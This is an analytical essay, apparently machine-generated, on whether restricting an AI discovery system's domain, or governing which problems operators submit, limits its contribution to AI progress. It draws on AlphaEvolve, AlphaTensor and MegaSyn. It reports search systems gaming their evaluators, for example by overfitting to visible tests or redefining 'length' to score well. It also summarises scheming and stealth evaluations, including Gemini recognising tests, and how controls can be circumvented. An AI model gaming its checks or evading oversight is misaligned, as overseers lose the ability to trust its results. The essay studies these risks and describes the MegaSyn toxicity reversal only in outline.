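# Control over which problems AI discovery systems are given, as a limit on their contribution to AI progress

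## How a discovery system works and what its operator supplies

A restricted discovery system is an AI system built or offered for a bounded kind of search, such as for proofs or faster algorithms, whose results a computer can check. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published several since 2022. These systems have found tighter packings of circles, shorter sorting routines and faster ways to multiply matrices, and Google has put some of their output into the software that trains its AI models.

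Opinions differ on that last use. A domain restriction limits what a system knows, or the kinds of problem and answer it can handle, whoever uses it. An AI-directed problem is one whose solution makes AI models cheaper, faster or better to train or run. The disagreement is over whether a domain restriction by itself limits what a discovery system can contribute to AI progress, or whether the contribution depends on who chooses the problems. If it depends on who chooses, then that choice is what needs governing, even when the company that owns the system makes it.

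### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

AlphaTensor had the narrowest task of the four systems described here. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) used it to look for methods of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers used in most AI computation. Each method corresponds to a way of writing one fixed three-dimensional array as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication per term. AlphaTensor searched for such sums and lost a point for every term. For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, it found a method that needs 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method known since 1969.

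The researchers then changed the score by adding a second term to the old reward r, giving r′ = r + λb, where b is the negative of the recipe's measured running time on a particular chip and λ is a weight that the user picks. They tried this on an Nvidia graphics processor and on a TPU, Google's own AI chip, and changed nothing else in the set-up. The new recipes ran faster on those chips than the 1969 method, although they need just as many multiplications.

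In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) had AlphaDev search for sorting routines among sequences of assembly instructions, the elementary commands of a processor. Each program's score combined its correctness on test inputs with either its length or its measured running time. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items takes 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version, and is now included in a widely used C++ library.

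FunSearch moved the search to programs written by a large language model, an AI that produces text and code. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) searched through short Python functions and scored them with an "evaluate" function that the user supplies. One such function measured the size of a cap set, a collection of points with no three in a line, and the search found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known in that dimension. Another measured how well a rule packs items into bins.

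Most of the current argument is about AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it rewrites whole files of code in any programming language, while FunSearch rewrote a single function of up to about 20 lines. AlphaEvolve may spend hours scoring a candidate on AI chips, but FunSearch had to finish scoring within 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. AlphaEvolve searches programs and scores them by whatever the user's code returns. It takes the problem as an input, whereas AlphaTensor's makers built the problem into the system.

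### The loop, step by step

A run starts from a description of the problem in ordinary language. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the manual for the commercial version, limits this description to 5,000 characters. The user can also attach background material, such as equations, constraints or notes on what has already failed.

The operator also supplies a seed program, the working code from which the search starts. It has to run, but it can perform badly. Novikov and colleagues allow single-line functions that return a constant. Two comment markers enclose the part of the code that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and the rest stays fixed. Their placement determines what the search can change. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* uses a forecasting model as an example. If the markers enclose the whole tuning routine, the search can replace the type of model,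 but if they enclose only the step that transforms the data, the search keeps the model and looks for better formulas for transforming its inputs.

The third input is the evaluator, the program that scores each candidate answer and so defines success. It returns one or more numbers, and higher is always better, so a user who wants a shorter running time uses the negative of the time as the score. An evaluator can be a few lines of code that count the edges of a graph, or it can train and test a machine-learning model. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends checking first that the code compiles and is safe to run, then that it works, and only then measuring how well it performs. A candidate that fails the first check gets a large penalty, such as minus a trillion, and skips the other two steps.

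From here the cycle repeats without human help. A prompt sampler draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others as inspiration. It assembles a prompt from their code and scores, the user's background material and any comments the evaluator returned about failures. A language model responds with an edit, which consists of a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edit to the parent to produce a new candidate, the evaluator scores it, and the candidate and its score go into the database.

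The sampler selects parent programs from the database. It favors programs with better scores, but the database also keeps dissimilar programs in circulation so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. Improvements accumulate over many rounds. One program in the white paper, which found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, was the product of 15 edits. Novikov and colleagues also tested the system with parts of the loop switched off. On both problems used in this test, results got worse when the models received the same seed program every time instead of earlier candidates. Results also got worse when the prompt lacked problem-specific background.

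AlphaEvolve is one of a growing number of systems that repeatedly propose, score and select programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) records 121 runs of four others and shows that a rising score can mislead. On a set of programming-contest problems, the programs that scored best during the search were scored again on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning they had improved the visible score without a matching gain on the hidden one. The loop optimizes whatever the evaluator measures, even if that differs slightly from what the operator wants.

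The objective of a run is what the problem description and the evaluator together direct it to improve. Objectives belong to individual runs, and AlphaEvolve itself has none beyond raising a number.

### Who supplies what

The owner of a discovery system is the organisation that holds it and decides who may use it. The operator is whoever submits a problem to it, and a submission is one such problem with its description, seed program and evaluator. Google owns AlphaEvolve. At first the operators were mostly Google's own researchers and engineers, while outside mathematicians such as Terence Tao suggested problems and advised on how to pose them. On 9 July 2026, Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

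The operator can also be an AI system. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes ready-made instructions that let an AI coding assistant configure an experiment, run the loop and merge the best result into the user's code. One sample request is to make a model's code faster.

Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* divides the work fairly clearly between the system's owner and its operator. The service provides the language models, the program database, the prompt sampler and the code that connects them, and the customer must design and build the evaluator. Similarly, in the white paper's overview diagram, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?".

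Operators have some control over how the system works, within limits that the owner sets. They may choose up to two models from a list of six versions of Gemini, Google's family of language models, and decide how often the system calls each. If they choose none, Google Cloud assigns a default, which has been gemini-4-argon since 26 October 2026. They can also set the number of candidates, from 2 to 100,000. They do not write the core instructions that go to the models. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* explains that the system varies these instructions automatically between generations to keep the models from repeating themselves.

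In the commercial service, the evaluator runs on a machine the operator chooses, and AlphaEvolve never executes it, according to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*. The service sends candidates to the operator, who returns scores. Google therefore holds the description, the code and the scores, but not necessarily the evaluator that produced them. This will matter for any attempt to keep records of what people submit.

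Published accounts differ on how much work the operator must do. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, gave AlphaEvolve 67 mathematical problems and report that preparing one usually took no more than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system for mathematics, describes experts who worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer it towards valid solutions. The few hours probably cover the time to a first attempt, and the many months the time to a well-posed problem. Both accounts find the difficulty in how solutions are checked and scored. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier, their word for the program that does this, has a large effect on how well the search performs.

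### One loop, two objectives

A beginners' tutorial from Google Cloud uses the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The seed program arranges the circles in rough concentric rings, and the markers enclose the functions that place and size them. The evaluator adds up the radii, but if any circles overlap or extend outside the square, it returns minus infinity and a note on what went wrong. The tutorial stops after ten candidates, which is only enough to show how the loop works. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues raised the best known total for the same problem from 2.634 to 2.635. This small improvement does not make training AI models any faster.

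Suppose the operator now wants to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs a core calculation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and details of the compiler, so engineers write a rule, called a tiling heuristic, to pick the size. The operator replaces the circle program with a working tiling heuristic as the seed. The new evaluator runs the kernel on a TPU with the tile sizes that the candidate picks, times it, and returns the time as a negative number.

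Google's engineers collected matrix shapes from users of a kernel used in training Gemini. They scored candidate tiling heuristics on half of the shapes and kept the other half to check that the winning heuristic also worked on shapes outside the search. Candidates could change only the tiling, not the arithmetic, so a bad one could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong. The winning heuristic went into production.

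| Part of the run | Circle packing | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Problem description (operator) | Fit 26 circles in a unit square with the largest total radius | Pick tile sizes that make matrix multiplication fastest |
| Seed program (operator) | Circles in concentric rings | A working tiling heuristic |
| Evaluator (operator) | Rejects overlaps, adds up the radii | Times the kernel on a TPU, returns the negative |
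| Available models, prompt sampler, database, selection method (owner) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The second problem is AI-directed, unlike the first, but the two differ only in the rows that the operator fills in. The tutorial makes the same point about its second exercise, a route-planning problem, for which "only the seed and the metric change".

A real operator would probably change other settings too, perhaps paying for a stronger model or a longer search, but those are options the owner already offers. Hardware is a more serious difference, because any laptop can add up radii, but timing a kernel requires the chip it is meant for. An operator without access to a TPU could submit the second problem but couldn't score the answers. This is only a weak obstacle when cloud companies rent such chips by the hour.

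AlphaEvolve is restricted to certain kinds of problems, and both problems qualify. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* excludes general programming help and requests that come without working code. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that depend on experiments done by hand. These limits restrict a problem's form but not its subject. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), accordingly says it can be applied to any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a computer can verify.

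Even the requirement for an automatic score is somewhat flexible. For goals that nobody can write as a formula, Google Cloud suggests showing an expert pairs of outputs, recording which one the expert prefers, and fitting a statistical model to those choices, which then serves as the evaluator. Google Cloud's worked examples for new users start with circle packing, and the most advanced is fine-tuning Gemma, one of Google's own language models.

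## The case that restricting the domain is enough

The idea that narrow AI systems could be safe is about ten years older than AlphaEvolve. Its early proponents worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at learning or at particular kinds of work, and about how to benefit from it before anyone knew how to make it trustworthy. They suggested building systems that excel at mathematics or engineering and know little about anything else.

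Four proposals, published between 2015 and 2025, supply the parts of an argument for relying on domain restrictions:

1. The gravest dangers from an AI system arise only if it models people, itself or its situation.
2. A restricted system has no such models.
3. Its answers are narrow, and people or programs can check them.
4. Its risk is therefore limited, whatever problem an operator submits.

No single proposal contains the whole argument, and most of the authors would hesitate to accept its conclusion. But if the argument works, an owner who has restricted a system's domain need not worry much about who submits which problems.

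### Why knowledge of people matters

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the most detailed support for the claim about people. Kumar and Garrabrant urge caution about putting human models (learned representations of what people want, approve of or do) into artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Their plainest reason is the risk of manipulation. Hiding its activity, breaking into a secure computer or persuading someone is much easier for a system that can predict which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook. A system that models people well is also similar in design to one that manipulates them, so a fairly small error in building it could have very bad consequences.

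Other errors also tend to matter less if the system has little information about people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the quantity that a system maximizes, a puzzle solver will avoid solving puzzles, while a system built to satisfy human preferences will act against them.

Human models also make a system's work harder to inspect. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AI system to plan public transport for a new city. If the system knows about transport but nothing about the people who examine its designs, their approval is decent evidence that the designs are good. If it has also learned what the examiners like, it may have found a bad design that looks good to them, so their approval is much weaker evidence.

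The case for domain restrictions infers safety from something a system cannot do. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* uses the same form of argument for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It treats two abilities as prerequisites for successful scheming: stealth, which is a model's ability to reason about oversight and get round it, and situational awareness, which is its ability to reason about itself, its environment and its deployment. The researchers built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, and none of the models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability.

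This makes the claim plausible for systems that are somewhat better than people at their work, but less so for systems that are vastly better. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed "STEM AI", a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. But he thought that, at the limit of capability, the best such systems would probably develop goals at odds with human interests. A system with goals of its own might look for more resources, and could learn about people in the process.

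### Keeping the knowledge out

How could anyone build a capable system that lacks this knowledge? Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, starts from AI that can already improve other AI, and writes its use as an operation:

Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI so that it scores better on the metric. If the metric measures performance on a broad range of tasks, the new AI is smarter. Drexler suggests measuring size (minimum description length, or MDL) instead, while requiring that the new AI can still learn and still pass a set of tests after suitable teaching. Facts about the world take up space and are easy to teach later, so a system under pressure to be small should drop them. For example, a system without Chinese vocabulary can't deduce it from first principles, so it lacks that knowledge until someone supplies it.

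People would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one specialty, using a curriculum they have audited. They could reset each copy to a saved state after every task, so that it keeps nothing from the problems it sees. They could also let it communicate only in forms such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. Drexler's examples of such specialists are theorem provers, designers of hypersonic aircraft and computer architects.

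STEM AI would pursue a similar goal through the choice of training problems. It would also use transparency tools, methods for examining a model's internal workings, to confirm that the model's reasoning stays within its domain. *Bounded AI might be viable* (Bagiński and Shovelain, 2025) specifies a system's abilities as well as its knowledge. A bounded system has enough ability to be useful in its domain but not enough of anything else to be dangerous. Drug research, for instance, does not require an understanding of politics. Bagiński and Shovelain cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as one that already brings important benefits and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

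Outside the most abstract domains, it is hard to keep a system completely ignorant of people. AlphaTensor came close, because it learned from a game played on arrays of numbers. But a transport problem is about people, and Kumar and Garrabrant add that even a set of puzzles carries some information about whoever wrote it. An engineering system needs even more information: to design a faster processor, it would have to know how existing factories work, which tools are available and what customers count as a working processor. Drexler concedes that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world.

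### Restrictions in the model and in the interface

All three methods restrict the model itself, so the system cannot do certain things because it lacks the knowledge or ability. AlphaEvolve is restricted at the interface instead. Google Cloud calls it a "specialized AI coding agent", but the specialization is in what it accepts and returns. Gemini, which generates the new code, is general-purpose, and operators can give it background documents as long as a thick novel. Gemini also has some knowledge of its situation, as *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that it sometimes correctly recognizes a test scenario as a test. The claim that a restricted system lacks models of people and of itself is therefore false for AlphaEvolve.

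Google is also unlikely to replace Gemini with a model that knows less. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results improve with a better underlying language model, whereas FunSearch used small models and gained nothing from larger ones. They also report that AlphaEvolve, a general-purpose system, outperformed the specialized AlphaTensor at matrix multiplication, improving the best known methods for 14 sizes. An owner who wanted the safety of a narrow model would probably have to accept worse results, even on narrow problems.

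An interface restriction still has some value. Bagiński and Shovelain distinguish a model from the larger system that contains it, and argue that the abilities of the whole system determine its effects. Inside AlphaEvolve, Gemini has no open-ended conversation in which it could persuade a user, and the system keeps its edits only if they score well. A scheming model there would have far fewer ways to act on its goals than an AI agent with a web browser and a company email account.

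However, Bagiński and Shovelain warn that controls added after training fail if the model is capable enough to circumvent them. In the commercial service, operators run AlphaEvolve's candidate programs themselves, so containing a harmful program depends on how carefully they have isolated the evaluator. An interface restriction is also much easier to undo than a restriction in the model would be, because the owner can offer the same Gemini model through a different product without retraining anything.

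### Checking the answers

The claim about checkable answers is the strongest part of the case for a system like AlphaEvolve because it does not depend on what the model knows. Anyone can verify the method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications by working through the algebra, regardless of what the model was thinking when it proposed the method. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes the general point that acceptance by a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for believing a result. Such an evaluator also answers Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about inspection, since a program that counts the edges of a graph has no tastes that a model could exploit.

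Much depends on what counts as "reliable". Kumar and Garrabrant argue that when people reject flawed designs and rework a system until its output passes, they gradually select for output that fools the people checking it. They consider this pressure much stronger when the optimization happens inside the system. AlphaEvolve's evaluator is inside the loop, where it selects among what may be thousands of candidates. The search can therefore find any gap between what the evaluator measures and what the operator wants, as the overfitted programs recorded by Pelleriti and colleagues illustrate. Experts may not know where these gaps are when they start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* observes that many details of an experiment emerge only once the first results arrive.

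Some evaluators reintroduce a model of humans. For goals without a formula, Google Cloud suggests an evaluator fitted to an expert's preferences. Such an evaluator is a model of human approval, which is Kumar and Garrabrant's central example of what to avoid. A search that optimizes for its score may well find answers that only look good to the expert.

Insisting on a reliable evaluator would remove such cases, but it would also exclude a good deal of medicine while allowing much of the engineering that goes into AI. That is awkward for anyone worried about AI progress. *The Calibration Turn* notes that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack cheap, clear evaluators without much noise. Computing has many of them. For example, a clock can time a kernel, and a test suite can check its output.

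### Risk from conduct and risk from results

The tiling heuristic that Google's engineers obtained from AlphaEvolve would have made Gemini faster to train even if the model behind it had known nothing about people and deceived nobody, and the checks had been perfect.

Risk from conduct is the risk that a system itself does harm, such as by deceiving its operators, sabotaging their work or escaping their control. Risk from results comes from people using the system's correct answers. Whether a system has models of people and of its own situation matters greatly to the risk from conduct but has little to do with the risk from results. Checking an answer can even increase its effect, because people are more willing to deploy code that has passed a test. The argument concludes that risk is limited whatever an operator submits, but this follows at best for risk from conduct.

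Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, partly separates stealth and situational awareness from machine-learning research and development. It has one capability level for the first and several for the second. A discovery system could therefore be harmless by the standard for stealth and still contribute a lot to research.

The proposals themselves contain warnings about the consequences of using these systems. Hubinger noted that technology from a STEM AI could make other advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to share human goals. A STEM AI could not help give other AI those goals, because its own safety comes from not thinking about people. Kumar and Garrabrant think it is not obvious that giving everyone, or a chosen few, access to a superhuman theorem prover would lead to a good future. Their doubt is about the people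 using the prover, and nothing in the prover itself resolves it.

Drexler assumes that competition will push people to use superintelligence before they can fully control it, and his low-risk path begins with "measured, repeatable, recursive improvement", so his plan was never meant to keep AI from improving AI. Its safety depends partly on the metric chosen for the Improve operation. If "smaller" were replaced with "smarter", the same machinery would produce a more powerful general system. Drexler also accepts that the techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because someone could combine safe specialists into a system with effectively unlimited abilities.

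Bagiński and Shovelain come closest to covering results. They ask for limits on a system's effects inside and outside its domain, the ability to interrupt those effects, and a boundary that makes it practically impossible for effects to spread outward. One of their examples is a software-writing agent that may not improve itself. AlphaEvolve would probably satisfy a narrow reading of that rule, because it never edits its own model. It edits a kernel, which Google's engineers install and use to train later versions of Gemini. Yet Novikov and colleagues describe the outcome as faster training of the language model underlying AlphaEvolve. A rule wide enough to cover this would have to forbid certain objectives, even when people carry out every step between the answer and the next model. Because such a rule restricts the problems a system is given, an owner could apply it to a system with any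 amount of knowledge.

### What a stricter restriction would exclude

An owner could try to limit results by domain alone, by excluding every subject whose answers reach AI development, starting with code for chips. Google Cloud currently lets operators name any programming language, and its examples include CUDA, which programs Nvidia's graphics processors, and Verilog, which describes circuits. Excluding such code would rule out faster kernels for training AI, but also the work in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, so a cloud company could analyze a hospital's patient records without seeing what they contain. These calculations take a lot of computing power, so researchers want to run them efficiently on AI chips. The exclusion would also hurt scientists who run molecular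 simulations on graphics processors.

Numerical linear algebra, the study of how to compute with matrices, is harder to give up because weather forecasting and structural engineering depend on it as well as AI. Excluding it would rule out AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result, a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, because a matrix multiplication problem can be posed as a question about splitting up a three-dimensional array, with no mention of matrices or AI.

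The mathematical work behind that result was close to AI research. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a seed program that searched for matrix methods by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks. AlphaEvolve changed the program's optimizer, which controls how the numbers are adjusted at each step. It also changed their starting values, added random noise and rewrote the loss function that scores them. Engineers adjust the same components when they train AI models. These particular changes may not be useful for language models, but a filter that sorts submissions by subject would have difficulty separating this kind of mathematics from AI research.

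Scheduling would also have to be excluded, because data centers use it to assign jobs to machines, and a better schedule frees computing power for AI. But many ordinary businesses have similar problems. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its warehouse routing by 10.4%. According to Google Cloud, the retailer Coolblue reduced the error in its demand forecasts by over 5% by adding new input features and combining several statistical models. This is a small piece of machine-learning engineering, but its purpose is to keep the right amount of stock. A ban on scheduling and machine-learning code that was broad enough to be reliable could block both projects.

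After these exclusions, the system could still pack circles and look for cap sets, but it would have lost most of its commercial value and much of its scientific value. Some AI-directed problems would presumably still get through in disguise. An owner could avoid most of the loss by excluding data-center schedules but not warehouse routes, or kernels for AI training but not for encryption. However, these exclusions depend on what the operator intends to do with the answer, so they give up the main attraction of a domain restriction, which is that it limits what the system can handle regardless of who uses it.

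### Whether a slow contribution is acceptable

A defender of domain restrictions can accept all this and still argue that the contribution is tolerable. In announcing AlphaEvolve's preview for cloud customers, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) report that the system cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If each later improvement also cut the remaining time by 1%, halving it would take 69 improvements. Each would be a piece of code that engineers can read, test and withdraw. This is a modest and unusually visible way for AI to speed up AI progress, compared with a general AI agent that runs its own research program.

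The comparison with general agents is a strong point. If a laboratory is going to seek faster kernels anyway, it is better to get them from a system with few opportunities for misconduct than from a general agent with many. Drexler argues similarly that safe access to powerful problem-solvers could give researchers more time to work out how to control AI, and could even help them do it.

AlphaEvolve's contribution to AI progress is slow because of how many AI-directed problems people submit, how much each answer saves and how quickly engineers put the answers to use, not because its domain is restricted. Google Cloud allows one customer project to run 30 experiments at once in each region, for up to seven days each, and Google's own engineers may face no such limit. Nothing in the system would prevent a laboratory from submitting every component of its training software, or a later model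 from finding savings much larger than 1%. The checks would not reveal that the pace had changed, because an evaluator scores one candidate at a time and does not track the combined effect of the accepted answers. Someone who accepts AlphaEvolve's contribution because it is slow therefore needs a way to detect whether it speeds up and to turn problems down if it does.

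## The case that the choice of problems decides the outcome

AlphaEvolve found a faster kernel for training Gemini because Google's engineers asked it for one. If they had asked only for circle packings, it would not have helped Gemini. The case for governing the choice of problems rests on generalizing from examples like this. A restricted system can still handle many problems whose solutions would advance AI, but it works on them only when an operator submits them. Its contribution to AI progress therefore depends on who submits problems and which ones they choose.

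### AI-directed problems inside a restricted domain

Problems aimed at improving AI fit AlphaEvolve's restrictions. To illustrate how to set up a run, Novikov and colleagues use a program that trains an image classifier. The comment markers enclose the neural network and the list of settings to try, and the evaluator returns measures such as accuracy. In the sample output, the language model proposes a different optimizer and a larger network, with six building blocks instead of three. AI researchers routinely make such changes. One of Google Cloud's sample requests for coding assistants is to evolve a loss function so that training converges better on a benchmark.

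Researchers use other systems of this type on similar problems. Pelleriti and colleagues describe GPU kernels as a particularly active area, because running time gives the search a clear signal.

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and it is hard to think of a protein whose shape would make an AI model cheaper to train. A theorem prover that accepted only statements about prime numbers would probably be similar. For such systems, restricting the domain may be enough to limit their contribution to AI progress.

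But a narrow domain can still be relevant to AI. AlphaTensor could only split up arrays of numbers, yet it produced faster matrix multiplication on two chips used for machine learning. Fawzi and colleagues gave it no prior knowledge of either chip, but its score included running times, which provided the information it needed. This makes it harder to limit a system by limiting its knowledge, because an operator can supply some of the missing knowledge through the evaluator.

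### What the operator contributes

AlphaEvolve also cannot replace the operator's objective with another, because it cannot modify the evaluation function, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*. It can still find unexpected ways to score well. One mathematician in that study discovered that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, warns of fast code with subtle errors that the tests do not catch.

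A search that exploits a loophole in its scoring can waste an operator's time, or worse, but it stays on the assigned problem because a loophole is useful only if it raises the assigned score. For example, a circle-packing run that exploits a loophole produces bad packings, not a faster kernel.

Operators also refine the problem after choosing a topic. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 200 each. They often launched a short run, looked at what went wrong and restarted with a modified version. One participant wanted to cover a set of points with as few hyperplanes (flat slices through a space) as possible. The search made little progress because its score did not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The participant and the developers discussed giving partial credit, with a high penalty for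 any points left uncovered, so that the score would improve as the search got closer to a solution.

InfoQ quotes the view that nearly all the published results of AlphaEvolve and similar systems owe their success to very well designed environments, although the language models get the attention. If that is right, whoever controls submissions controls something the search badly needs. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that progress also depends on the search procedure and the underlying model, which the owner supplies, so the operator should not get all the credit.

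### Three sets of problems

A little notation makes it easier to compare a domain restriction with control over submissions. Let P be the set of problems that a system can handle, A the set of AI-directed problems, and S the set of problems that operators submit. Count only submissions that the system can handle, so that S lies inside P. Let v(p) be the value of solving problem p for AI progress, measured for instance as the share of training cost that the answer saves. The system's contribution C is then:

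C = sum of v(p) over all problems p in both S and A

A domain restriction shrinks P. Since S lies inside P, C cannot exceed the total value of the problems in both P and A, so a smaller P can lower this maximum. Governance shrinks S, which lowers C even if the maximum stays high.

A domain restriction is therefore enough by itself only if little of A, measured by value, lies in P, since a single kernel may be worth more than a hundred minor savings. The overlap is close to empty for AlphaFold, but for AlphaEvolve it includes at least kernels, loss functions and the design of neural networks.

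The value of an answer also depends on who gets it. Novikov and colleagues point out that improvements to Google's computing infrastructure are highly valuable because the components run repeatedly over a long period. A university group that found the same tiling heuristic would save much less computing, unless it published the heuristic and a large laboratory adopted it.

### An invented example

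Suppose that in one year a discovery system solves 50 AI-directed problems, and each answer saves 0.1% of the cost of training an AI model. These numbers are invented. Together the answers save about 5%. (The exact figure is 4.9%, because each saving applies to a cost that earlier savings have already reduced, but simple addition is close enough.)

The owner could restrict the system's domain so that it can no longer handle 40% of the AI-directed problems. That leaves 30 problems and a saving of 3%. The owner could instead keep the domain as it is and review every submission. A review that stops 90% of the AI-directed problems leaves five, which save 0.5%.

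Now suppose the owner's staff submit 45 of the 50 problems and are exempt from the review. The review stops 90% of the other five, so on average half a problem gets through. That makes 45.5 problems in total and gives a saving of 4.55%, almost as much as with no review.

| Measure (invented figures) | AI-directed problems left | Training cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5% |
| Domain restriction that removes 40% | 30 | 3% |
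| Review that stops 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| Same review, owner exempt | 45.5 | 4.55% |
| Domain restriction, plus review with owner exempt | 27.3 | 2.73% |

The example will often favor review because 90% is larger than 40%, and nobody has measured either figure for a real system. The effect of exempting the owner is more informative. On these figures, the domain restriction does better than a review that exempts the owner once the owner submits 28 or more of the 50 problems, because the restriction applies to whoever submits a problem. Someone who thinks the choice of problems matters most should therefore care strongly about whether the rules cover the owner and, if they don't, should prefer a domain restriction to a review that covers only outsiders.

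The last row assumes that the restriction removes the same share of the owner's problems as of everyone else's. But an owner is unlikely to design a restriction that excludes its own most valuable problems. The owner could also keep an unrestricted version for its staff, which would make the restriction an access policy.

The assumption of equal savings is unrealistic too. Suppose that one of the 50 answers saves 1% and the others still save 0.1% each. A review that stops 90% of the problems but misses five, including the big one, lets through a total saving of 1.4%, nearly three times as much as when the savings were equal. A reviewer cannot look out for the big one, because nobody knows how well a search will do until it has run. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it beat the best known answer on about 20% of them.

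### A drug-design system with one term reversed

Evidence that the objective matters comes from chemistry. In 2020, the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases, to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug design. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to find out using the company's own software, MegaSyn.

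MegaSyn generates candidate molecules and scores them, normally penalizing predicted toxicity. For a demonstration published in 2022, Urbina, Ekins and colleagues reversed this term so that the score rewarded predicted toxicity instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that MegaSyn, running on a 2015 Mac, proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina told the magazine that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

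MegaSyn's domain stayed the same after the change. It still generated only molecules, so restricting it to molecules would not have prevented the result. In the notation above, the dangerous problem was already in P, and the only difference was that somebody submitted it.

The case also complicates Kumar and Garrabrant's point that a reversed sign usually matters less in a system with little information about people. A reversed sign directed MegaSyn towards poisons even though it was not designed to satisfy human preferences. Having little information about what people want does not make a system much safer if its domain includes things that can kill them.

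Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, say that methods of this kind work equally well when the sign of their objective is reversed. They stress that the demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect such a system, but not that the proposed molecules are toxic, because nobody made or tested them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs have repeatedly failed to turn theoretical possibilities into practical ones. She thinks regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology could readily help someone develop a weapon.

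This is a good objection to treating 40,000 candidates as 40,000 weapons. It has less force against AI-directed problems, where an answer needs much less work before it has an effect. To score a kernel, the evaluator has to run it on a real chip, so by the end of the search the operator has working code and a measurement of its speed. Engineers still have to test and install it, but they do this routinely.

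In another respect, the chemical case is easier to govern, because the purpose of a score that rewards toxicity is obvious. But a score that rewards speed could come from a weather service or an AI laboratory.

Ekins suggested a safeguard that combines features of a domain restriction and an access policy. A company could offer its software only through an interface that keeps predicted toxicity low in every search. Users could choose the disease and the rest of the objective, but they could not make the search favor toxic molecules.

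It is hard to see how Google could do the same for AlphaEvolve. Chemists have programs that predict toxicity, but nobody has a program that measures how useful a piece of code would be for AI development, so Google has nothing to subtract from the score. Even if such a program existed, customers of the commercial service compute the scores on their own machines and could leave the penalty out.

The demonstration also shows that rules for outside customers can leave a system's owner exempt, since the people who reversed the term worked for the company that owned MegaSyn. Urbina and Ekins worried that they might have crossed an ethical line even by running the program, and only their own judgment kept them from narrowing down the list or testing any of the molecules.

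### Answers that turn out to be useful for AI

Reviewers can only consider the uses that somebody foresees. A mathematician with no interest in AI might submit a question about splitting up arrays, and engineers might use the answer years later to multiply matrices faster when they train models. The problem would have been in A from the start, but neither the mathematician nor a reviewer could have known it.

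*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes a borderline case, because the work is meant to improve encryption but its code runs on AI chips. Nobody has shown that it speeds up AI, and it may never do so, but a trick for using the chips more efficiently could help engineers who train models on them.

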